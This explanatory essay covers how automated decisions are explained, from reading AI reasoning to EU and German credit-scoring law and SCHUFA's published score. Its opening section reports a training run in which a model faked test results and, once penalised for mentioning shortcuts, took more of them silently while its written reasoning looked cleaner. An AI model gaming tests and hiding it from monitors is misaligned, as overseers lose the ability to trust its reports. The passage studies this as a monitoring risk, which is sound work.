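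Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that monitors can learn a lot from a model's stated reasoning as long as it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour, even if it does not reflect every internal step. To catch a model planning fraud, for example, a monitor needs the word "fraud" to appear in the reasoning, but does not need an accurate account of how the model adds.

### Penalising what a model writes

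This usefulness depends on how developers train the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Taking a shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

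Cheng (2026) quotes the findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

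If the model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, the penalty makes both the faking and the writing less likely. If it fakes the result without writing about it, the grader is less likely to notice, and the high score reinforces what it did.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 open. By the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth, so most of the 61% drop in telling words would have come from the model using fewer of them about shortcuts it still mentioned. Anyone who tracked only those words would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

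A developer who penalises incriminating reasoning therefore risks hiding the behaviour instead of stopping it. A regulator that rewarded companies for models whose reasoning looked harmless would create the same risk.

Written reasoning may also come to contain fewer of the steps that matter. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. People need tools like attribution graphs to read those steps.

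### Do people meet a higher standard?

If people cannot reliably say why they chose a pair of stockings, it may seem unfair to expect more from a machine. Zerilli and three colleagues made this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard, perhaps because those critics overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are.

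Psychologists have found some evidence of such overestimation. Emma Young (2022) reports a study by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the double standard argument into two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in certain kinds of situations.

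The premise about equal transparency is plausible for self-reports, since Haiku's account of its addition is no worse than the shoppers' account of their choice. The other premise is much weaker, because how much transparency we can reasonably demand depends partly on how much is possible. A bank can rerun its model with one input changed, but it can't do that with a loan officer. The stakes also differ, since a bias in a widely used model affects many more people than one loan officer's hidden bias.

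Institutions don't rely on self-reports to check human decisions either. Universities hide candidates' names from examiners because an examiner's sincere statement that the name made no difference is poor evidence. Treating machines and people alike would mean hiding or changing the name and seeing whether the machine's mark changes.

### Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

People usually explain each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, without mentioning neurons. For example, we might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to explain AI systems in a similar way. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain. Belief and desire are different attitudes towards a proposition.

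Most current tools find concepts, but Chalmers thinks finding concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either. If a system represents that members of some group are refused loans, this might be a belief or a goal, and a regulator would react very differently to the two.

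An example from Lindsey and colleagues illustrates the missing information. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 push its output towards "9". Other features detect that the expression has another step, and Haiku uses the 9 to reach 27. The content is the same whether 9 is the final answer or an intermediate result, so the researchers had to trace what happened next to determine its role.

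Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. The log would be a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities. In a neural network, the currently active ones would be found in its current activity, and dormant ones, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be found in its weights. For Haiku's sum, the log might include "the total is about 92" and "the total ends in 5". Unlike Haiku's own explanation, these entries would be drawn from the mechanism that computed the sum.

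A language model may have no mind and therefore no beliefs, so Chalmers uses broader notions of belief and desire that do not require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target, which is enough to explain why it turns the heating on. He also accepts that belief and desire may prove too crude for AI and that researchers may need to invent better categories.

Deciding which beliefs and goals to ascribe is harder. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about an imaginary man called Karl could work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had allowed himself only the facts about behaviour. Researchers with a model's weights have the kind of evidence Lewis assumed, while a user can observe only the model's behaviour, as in Davidson's version of the problem.

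The Google run shows why the difference matters for AI. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was becoming less likely to take shortcuts, and only an examination of its solutions showed otherwise. A thought log would be most valuable in such a case, but it would need to change when researchers change the model's internal state, a test that Haiku's explanation fails.

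## A refused phone contract: what EU law counts as an explanation

A mobile phone operator refused a contract for 10 euros a month to an Austrian woman, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the bureau gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. Like Haiku's account of its addition, this information did not match what had happened inside the system. But CK had a legal right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what that right includes.

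The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to give CK this information, and in 2019 a federal court confirmed that the bureau had failed to do so. The bureau had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had calculated her score. It added nothing after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the bureau owed her.

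### The expert's list and the Court's answer

The Vienna court thought that only an expert could say what was missing. The expert it appointed held that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the bureau had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value, as when everyone between 30 and 39 gets the same number of points for age

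In the toy credit model, the applicant would receive her two inputs, the formulas, the values of h1 and h2, and the information that h2 is zero for anyone up to a month behind. She could then derive her score, so the expert's list amounts to a covering-law explanation.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. It must find simple ways to tell people which criteria it relied on, and they must be able to understand which of their data it used.

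This does not forbid formulas. The toy model's formulas are short and might help an applicant who can read them. But an account can meet all of Hempel's conditions and still fall short of what EU law requires.

The Court began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words mean "important". The English and German words can mean both "understandable" and "of some value". The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. It then considered the purpose of the information. The GDPR lets people give their view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

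### Truth and trade secrets

The Vienna court had worried that the right would be worthless if a company could give incorrect information. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" rules this out, at least in principle. The bureau has to explain how it arrived at the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract. If it calculated the more flattering score by a different method, it has to explain the difference too. The Court therefore imposes a factivity condition, under which even a clear account of a method the bureau did not use for that assessment would not be enough.

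It is harder to check whether an explanation is true. The expert had wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Such a list could expose a false explanation. If the toy applicant found somebody on it with her income and arrears but a score of 1.5, she would know that the lender had not used the formula it sent her to score them both. The Vienna court asked whether information is "meaningful" only if it lets the person make such checks, but the Court of Justice did not adopt that test.

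The bureau had argued from early on that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. A company that considers information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. A judge who had seen the toy model's six weights might let the lender keep them secret but order it to tell the applicant that, for someone like her, arrears beyond the first month count four times as heavily.

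This procedure reveals the real method to somebody who could notice that the explanation is false. However, the Court describes it as a way to balance interests, and it starts only when a company claims secrecy. A person who suspects that an explanation is false can still complain to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs.

### Van Fraassen's why-questions

Because the Court considers what the information is for, its standard is close to the pragmatic account of explanation. Van Fraassen's version divides a why-question into three parts. The *topic* is the statement the questioner wants explained, such as "the lender refused me". The *contrast class* contains the topic and the alternatives to it. The *relevance relation* determines what kind of fact can serve as an answer. An answer has the form "the topic is true, and the alternatives are not, because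 A", where A stands in the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class.

Suppose the toy applicant has a neighbour who is also a month and a half behind but earns 2,500 euros a month. The neighbour scores 2 × 2.5 − 4 × 1.5 + 3 = 2, so the lender approves him. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not her neighbour, the answer is her income, because both are equally far behind. If she asks why it refused her this year after approving her last year, when she had the same income and no arrears, the answer is her arrears.

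The relevance relation is easier to overlook. Someone who asks why the applicant's score is −1 instead of 2 may want to know what event in her life lowered it, such as losing her job. An engineer who uses the same words may want to know which steps in the program produced the number. The two questions have the same topic and the same alternatives, but different facts are relevant to each.

Van Fraassen used this idea to deal with the flagpole problem. He wrote a short story in which a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a particular terrace at sunset. He thought that the shadow's length does explain the tower's height in that setting. The obvious reply is that the height is explained by the man's wish for such a shadow, which he had before the shadow existed.

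CK's case involved two contrasts. She could ask why the operator had refused her instead of giving her a contract, and why the bureau had rated her uncreditworthy when its own letter showed very good standing. The Court of Justice explicitly addressed the second question by requiring the bureau to explain the difference between the two results. The expert's list doesn't mention this contrast, though CK might have worked out the difference from the formula and her values.

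A company can also accept a customer but refuse the way he wants to pay. In a case that reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (gesetzefinden.at, 2026), a mail-order company checked whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments. A bad report from a credit bureau could lead to an automatic refusal of these options. A customer refused in this way wants to know why the company would not trust him to pay later, and its willingness to sell him the goods does not explain that.

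### Whether anything can count as relevant

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon attacked this account in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) because van Fraassen puts no restrictions on the relevance relation. For any two true statements, A and P, and some false alternatives to P, we can define a relevance relation that holds between A and P with those alternatives. A then answers the question "why P?", so any truth can explain any other. Their example is an astrologer who explains the date of President Kennedy's death by the position of the stars and planets when Kennedy was born.

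Van Fraassen also proposed judging an answer by how probable it is given what we already know, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether some other answer does better. These tests would normally exclude the stars. But we usually know already that the topic is true, so how strongly an answer favours it has to be measured against only part of our background knowledge. Van Fraassen admitted that he had no general rule for choosing this part and left the choice to the context.

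That leaves room for abuse. Suppose the toy applicant knows about the lender's policy only from the letter that cited the last digit of her telephone number. The digit then seems to favour a refusal. Excluding it requires Woodward's condition that an answer is relevant only if the outcome actually depends on it. Kitcher and Salmon similarly concluded that the pragmatic account needs an objective theory of relevance, which Hempel and his successors had been trying to provide.

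A defender can accept this and still keep the contrast class, because the facts that the refusal depends on are those that could belong to an answer, and the question determines which of them to give. The refusal depends on the toy applicant's income as well as her arrears, and we can tell only from her question which of the two she needs to hear about.

The Court of Justice treats information as relevant only if it helps the person contest the decision and describes what the company actually did with the data. Without the second condition, a false explanation could qualify. The letter that gave the toy applicant's address as the reason might do well on van Fraassen's tests, which compare an answer with what she already believes about her district, but it fails the Court's standard because it is false.

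### Achinstein on correct and good explanations

Peter Achinstein's version of the pragmatic account, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), starts with the act of explaining. A person explains something by saying words that are intended to make it understandable by letting the audience know that they correctly answer the question. A lender can say "You were six weeks behind" as an explanation, but can also say the same words as a reproach or to end the conversation.

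Achinstein distinguishes a *correct* explanation, which gives a correct answer to the question, from a *good* one, which is also suited to making its audience understand in the way that matters to them. Correctness doesn't depend on the audience. A bureau that sent CK its true formula would therefore give her a correct explanation, but probably not a good one. If it sent her a clear account of a calculation it hadn't used, she might be satisfied, but the explanation would be incorrect.

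Achinstein's account fits the judgment better than van Fraassen's does, because it makes truth and intelligibility separate requirements. But it doesn't settle who must be able to understand the company's explanation. Achinstein would consider the actual audience, so a statistician and a person who struggles with percentages might need different letters. A bureau that answers thousands of requests will want to send everybody the same letter. The GDPR requires plain language, which suggests that the bureau should write for the less expert reader.

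### Counterfactual explanations

The Court of Justice said that the Vienna court might find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if, for example, the bureau told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what they would have to change to get a better one, without having to see inside the system.

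Their method looks for an altered record x′ that is as close as possible to the person's real record x but gets the desired output y′. It does so by finding the x′ that minimises

λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d measures the distance between the two records. The squared term is large when the model's output for the altered record is far from the desired output, y′. The number λ sets the weight of this term, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

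Suppose we want a score of 1.1 for the toy applicant, whose record is (1, 1.5), and measure distance by adding up the changes in income and arrears. Reducing her arrears to 0.9 gives exactly 1.1, so the squared term is zero and the distance is 0.6. Reducing them only to 1.2 gives a score of 0.2, which misses the target by 0.9. The square of that is 0.81, and the distance is 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the total is 0.6 for the larger change and 0.081 + 0.3 = 0.381 for the smaller one, so the program picks the smaller change, which would not get her the loan. If λ is 10, the totals are 0.6 and 8.4, so it picks the larger change, which would get her the loan.

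The lender would approve this applicant if her income stayed at 1,000 euros and her arrears were less than one month, or if her arrears stayed at a month and a half and her income were above 2,000 euros. These statements are exactly true of the model, whereas a surrogate model only approximates it. They also satisfy Woodward's account directly, and they reveal little that the lender might want to protect, because they disclose two points on the border between approval and refusal but none of the six weights.

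Their weakness is that they don't show whether the cutoff is in the right place. An applicant who learns that she needed to earn 2,000 euros cannot tell from this whether people in her position who earn less default more often.

### Choosing which change to report

The applicant could also combine smaller changes. With an income of 1,500 euros, her arrears would have to be under 1.25 months. Infinitely many combinations would work, but a letter can list only a few.

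The measure of distance makes the choice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies among the people in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xk − x′k| / MADk

To calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD), one takes the median of an input, works out how far each person's value is from it, and takes the median of those distances. The measure tends to favour large changes to one or two inputs over small changes to many, which keeps the explanation short.

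To reach the border, the applicant must reduce her arrears by 0.5 or raise her income by 1. If the typical variation is 0.5 for both inputs, the distances are 1 for arrears and 2 for income, so the letter will mention arrears. If the typical variation is 1 for income and only 0.25 for arrears, the distances are 2 for arrears and 1 for income, so the letter will mention income, even though the model and the applicant are the same. If more than half of the people in the data have no arrears, the typical variation in arrears is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so somebody at the lender has to choose another measure.

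The choice can determine whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, she was only half a month behind and a clerk typed 1.5 by mistake. If the lender tells her that she needed arrears of less than a month, she will see that something is wrong, because she did have less. If the lender tells her that she needed an income above 2,000 euros, that is equally true of how the model treated the record, but she will probably accept the refusal and look for a better job. A lender that wants few complaints has a reason to prefer the explanation about income.

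Wachter and her colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here. The Court of Justice set no rule for choosing among them, and said only that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient. Under the rest of the judgment, a single counterfactual is unlikely to be enough. The letter about income doesn't mention arrears, so the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had used them. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds that people must be able to understand both which data the company used and how it used them. The safest letter would therefore list the inputs with their values and give at least one counterfactual for each input that could have changed the result.

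### The SCHUFA judgments

The phone operator refused CK, but a different company had calculated her score. In such cases the credit bureau can say that it only supplies a number, while the bank or phone company can say that the number came from the bureau. The Court of Justice had dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A woman had complained to Hesse's data protection authority that she still could not understand how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the authority refused to act because it thought SCHUFA had answered her sufficiently, and the court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice for a ruling. As the law firm Heuking (2026) summarises that ruling, calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive in a third party's action, such as granting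 a loan. The bureau that calculated the score then has to explain it.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both Luxembourg rulings to the cases of four people who had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. Pfitzer (2026) describes one of them in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. SCHUFA had sent him a table of all the scores it had passed to companies in the past year. The table used plus and minus signs to rate the kinds of data about him, such as earlier payment problems and the length of his credit history, and gave probabilities that he would meet his obligations. SCHUFA did not explain why these probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank.

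The regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell him which criteria influenced his score "most strongly", how it weighted them, and how informative the score was. The Federal Court overturned the order and sent the case back. It found both phrases too vague and held that Dresden had been wrong to treat the question of whether the score had harmed him as irrelevant. Under the GDPR, SCHUFA owes him an explanation of its calculation only if a company relied decisively on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with him. SCHUFA maintains that it calculates one of his scores, the "base score" of 20.22%, only for his own information. If that is true, he has no right to an explanation of it.

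A customer can rarely prove what happened inside a bank, so the Federal Court made the proof easier. The customer has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an unfavourable decision about a contract came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Pfitzer notes that six higher regional courts had required more proof. The legal duty to explain depends on whether the score caused the refusal, and the judges accept closeness in time as provisional evidence that it did. This evidence is weak by scientific standards, since the bank may have had other reasons, but it is the bank and SCHUFA who could produce better evidence.

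Where the duty applies, SCHUFA's table was not enough. The company must explain the criteria behind its plus and minus ratings and how it weighs the kinds of data against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing scores. This question again has a contrast class, because the man wants to know why the figure was 2.13% on one occasion when it was 22.43% on another. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

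The Dresden court has yet to decide how much detail SCHUFA must give. According to Blasek (2025), SCHUFA used more than 250 criteria for its scores for six industries. A full list of these criteria and their weights would be no easier to understand than a formula. The judgment calls for an explanation by kind of data, and Rijo lists six kinds, few enough to cover in a letter.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) welcomes the easier proof but argues that the Federal Court has turned a right to control information about oneself into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Someone who wants to know how SCHUFA rates her before she applies for a flat can't find out until she has been turned down.

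Her criticism is strongest for mistakes in the weighting, which outsiders cannot find without an explanation. It is weaker for mistakes in the data. As the Court of Justice pointed out, people have a separate right to see the data a company holds about them and check its accuracy, whether or not they have been refused anything. The toy applicant could use this right to find the clerk's error before she applied, provided the clerk had already made it.

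### New rules on credit and on AI

A month after the judgments, Germany changed its law. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) added a section on scoring, § 37a, to the Federal Data Protection Act, effective 20 November 2026. Anyone who calculates such a score must tell the person, on request and in plain language, which data and criteria they used, how they weighted the most influential ones, how informative the particular score is, and who received it. They must keep the necessary information for a year. The person may also contest a decision that rests on the score and have a human decide.

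This law contains both phrases that the Federal Court had found too vague for a court order, so courts will now have to define them. It also goes further than the GDPR. Pfitzer reports the Federal Court's view that the GDPR gives no right to learn how informative a score is, because the right of access does not cover a model's scientific soundness.

The wording of § 37a does not make the explanation depend on a refusal, which seems to meet Hubrig's objection. However, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities, says that the section applies directly only to automated decision-making. If no company has relied on a person's score, there may have been no automated decision, and SCHUFA could argue that the person has no claim under the new section either. The authorities still want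 companies to take account of the section's limits on data when they calculate other scores.

Germany passed this law along with its rules for the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian parliament. Article 18 of the directive covers lenders that use automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. She can also give her point of view and request a review. These rights apply even if the computer did not decide alone, so the toy applicant would have them even if an employee had signed her refusal. CK probably would not have had them, because the directive does not treat an ordinary contract for a continuing service, paid for monthly, as credit.

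Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to reach a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions in which a person made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated credit scores.

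It is less clear when anyone can use Article 86. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Most of the postponed duties are in Chapter III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new date as applying to systems that fall under those rules. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would therefore have to argue that a system can count as high-risk before the classification rules take effect.

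Companies now face several overlapping duties to explain, and one explanation may not satisfy them all. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared duties under European and German law in *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) and concluded that different laws require different properties from an explanation, which existing methods do not fully provide. One of the main gaps was correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model does. That gap is serious after the judgment in CK's case, which requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". A bureau that sent out LIME or SHAP feature attributions could not assume that they described that procedure.

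### Why people should have such a right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral argument for these duties in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases the right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, her term for the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about their lives. For this, people need to know the rules in advance so they can plan how to meet them, and to know afterwards how an institution applied its rules so they can hold it to account for mistakes and unfairness.

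In her view, this takes both a causal explanation of how the rules led to the decision and a normative explanation of why the institution considers those rules justified. For the toy applicant, the normative explanation would have to draw on the records of past borrowers, because the model's formulas provide only the causal one.

By this argument, the GDPR gives people about half of what they need. The judgment in CK's case entitles her to the causal explanation. But the Federal Court ruled that SCHUFA need not explain how informative its scores are, which leaves out much of the normative explanation. The court also insists on a harmful decision, which makes it hard for people to plan ahead. Germany's new § 37a supplies some of what is missing. It requires information on how informative a score is, and it bans some inputs, including age, sex, name and address. The Bundestag also required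 bureaus to be able to show, by a scientifically recognised method, that the data they use matter for the prediction. Banning inputs protects people who never ask for an explanation, so it partly replaces the right to one instead of extending it.

The right arguably asks too much of individuals. CK obtained a final court ruling in October 2019, then waited another five years and four months for the Court of Justice in Luxembourg to explain what it entitled her to. Few people would persist that long over a contract that cost 10 euros a month. An authority that inspected the bureau could have helped everyone the bureau had scored.

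Even with inspections, applicants would still need individual explanations. An inspector would see nothing unusual in the figure that the clerk mistyped. Only the applicant can recognise the mistake, and only if the lender tells her which figure it used.

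## A credit score published in full

SCHUFA introduced a new credit score on 17 March 2026 and published the points behind it, seven months before Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on its older scores. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the new score's twelve criteria replace about 250 data attributes. The points for each criterion add up to a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and promises that people can calculate it from their own data without knowledge of statistics.

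Rudin argues for readable models partly because people can find the mistakes in them. SCHUFA has gone further than the pneumonia researchers by showing its model to everyone it scores.

### Working out one score

Imagine a woman called Jana who moved to Leipzig eight months ago. She has had a current account with an overdraft for four years and a credit card for eighteen months. In the past year she opened a second current account and, a few months later, applied for another credit card. A phone company and an online shop also checked her credit, in different months. She has no other debts and has always paid her bills.

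SCHUFA's own pages give the points for nine of the twelve criteria. The other three concern credit lines, new instalment loans and the time left on such loans. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the points for these three as shown on SCHUFA's site on 19 March.

| Criterion | Jana's record | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 4 years | 23 | 69 |
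| Age of oldest credit card | 18 months | 23 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | 6 | 94 |
| Age of newest credit line | No credit line | 36 | 36 |
| Account and card applications in past 12 months | 2 | 44 | 117 |
| Credit checks by non-banks in past 12 months | 2 | 71 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out in past 12 months | None | 66 | 66 |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | No loan | 61 | 61 |
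| Status of instalment loans | Never had one | 9 | 19 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | | **641** | **999** |

This is a covering-law explanation short enough for an applicant to use. If SCHUFA wrongly recorded a third application for an account or card, she would get no points in that row, and her total would be 597. She could trace the missing 44 points to the mistake.

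Jana can also work out counterfactual explanations herself, instead of relying on the few that a company chooses to put in a letter. SCHUFA gives 82 points for a single account or card application in the past year, so her score will rise to 679 once the older of her two applications is more than twelve months old, if nothing else changes.

Some of the rules are surprising. SCHUFA awards 24 points to people with no credit card. People with a card get no points for the first six months, 14 for the next six, and 23 after a year. Jana's card still earns her one point less than having no card would. Someone with no recent applications who gets a first card immediately loses 59 points, 24 for the card and 35 for the application.

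The published pages leave a few gaps. SCHUFA explains that the points for an address rise every year for ten years but lists only some of the steps. People stay in the lower category for 30 days after completing a year, so someone who has just passed an anniversary could easily get the sum wrong. SCHUFA warns that an inquiry from a debt collector lowers the score for twelve months, but the points it lists for payment defaults don't show by how much. It offers a free online account with a tool that explains the score, which should help with the missing steps.

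Specialists have misstated the criteria even though they are published. The list in Huertas, written for financial firms, includes the consumer's age and the number of telephone contracts, neither of which is among the twelve.

### Complaints about a public formula

According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same score class under the new system, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, most often from "excellent" to "good". SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people. If the percentages applied to all of them, more than five million would have dropped a class.

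SCHUFA also says that the new score predicts defaults very accurately and that its corporate customers' tests confirm this. Huertas gives no accuracy figure, whereas Caruana and colleagues published the AUC of each pneumonia model. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether SCHUFA gave up any accuracy to make the score simpler.

In June 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a study of complaints based on case reports from consumer advice centres between March and May. These reports describe particularly striking cases, so they cannot show how common the problems are, as vzbv acknowledges.

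People reported that their ratings had fallen even though their finances and payment habits had not changed. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available cash and no debts had only 695 points. Some had asked SCHUFA for reasons and received general information or no reply. Another man wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, but it would do so only if he supplied an official certificate, which he would have to pay for.

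Critics also complained that the criteria penalise sensible behaviour, such as moving to a cheaper bank, and some people felt they had to stop switching providers to protect their scores. SCHUFA itself advises people to choose financial products they can keep for a long time. But if many people kept old credit cards just to gain points on their credit score, the age of a card would become a weaker sign of who pays their bills.

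People found the score opaque even though its formula was public. Many of them were asking why their rating was worse than before, and the new table shows only how the new score is calculated. To explain the change, they would also need the old formula, which SCHUFA had treated as a trade secret. SCHUFA does disclose one difference: credit inquiries made up 40% of the old score for banks and make up about 20% of the new one. Someone with very few inquiries may have a worse rating because of this, but cannot calculate how much worse.

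One man complained that he could not see how to improve his score. The table shows how, so he may have missed it or not understood it. The day after the new score came out, *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood the logic behind it.

### Rules that people can follow but find strange

Other complaints came from people who understood a rule but objected to it. One person in the vzbv study asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

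The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas distinguish two problems in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous or complicated for a person to grasp. It is *nonintuitive* if people can grasp the rules but cannot see why they should predict anything. The mammogram classifier, with its eleven million weights, is inscrutable. SCHUFA gives no points for a few months at an address and 94 for twenty years. Anyone can grasp that rule, but it is nonintuitive to people who see no link between moving house and paying bills.

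Publishing the points can solve only the problem of inscrutability. Selbst and Barocas argue that people often want an explanation so that they can use their intuition to judge whether a model's rules are justified. Intuition worked for the asthma rule, because doctors could see that the rule made no medical sense. It is a poor guide when a rule is merely strange, since the rule may reflect a real pattern that nobody had noticed. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including what they set out to predict, which data they used and what choices they made.

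SCHUFA gives a short reason for each rule. For example, it says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why twenty years at an address should earn 94 points. To justify the number, SCHUFA would have to show how default rates vary with length of residence among people who are alike on the other eleven criteria, and the points table contains no such evidence.

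The 55 points for a mortgage have a different weakness. SCHUFA explains that people with mortgages default less often because banks check them especially thoroughly and usually lend to people whose finances are stable. The mortgage is therefore a sign of a bank's earlier judgement. On Woodward's account, having a mortgage helps to explain a person's score, because taking one out would add 55 points. But SCHUFA's explanation gives no reason to think that taking one out would make anyone more likely to pay their bills.

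A similar problem affects the 22-year-old in the vzbv study who objected that SCHUFA treats the normal circumstances of his age as risks. He may be wrong to think that short histories don't predict defaults, and Jäger reports SCHUFA's reply that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent". But he loses points partly because of his age, although age is not one of the criteria. If his first bank contract dates from his eighteenth birthday, he gets 23 of the 69 points available for that criterion, however carefully he has managed his money. Anyone can now work this out from SCHUFA's published weights and argue about whether it is fair, which was much harder while the weights were secret.

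### The risk behind the number, and the lender's decision

SCHUFA replaced the percentages in its old scores with points to make them clearer. Points are easier to add up, but Jana cannot tell from the table how many people in a hundred with a score of 641 fail to pay. Huertas warns against converting between the two, since an old score of 98.5% does not become 985 points.

Whether refusing her is reasonable depends on that missing number. If three in a hundred such people default, a lender that refuses them all loses 97 reliable customers to avoid three defaults. If thirty in a hundred default, the refusal is much easier to defend. Germany's new scoring law includes a duty to explain how informative a score is. If courts decide that this duty covers the risk of default, she may eventually get the number.

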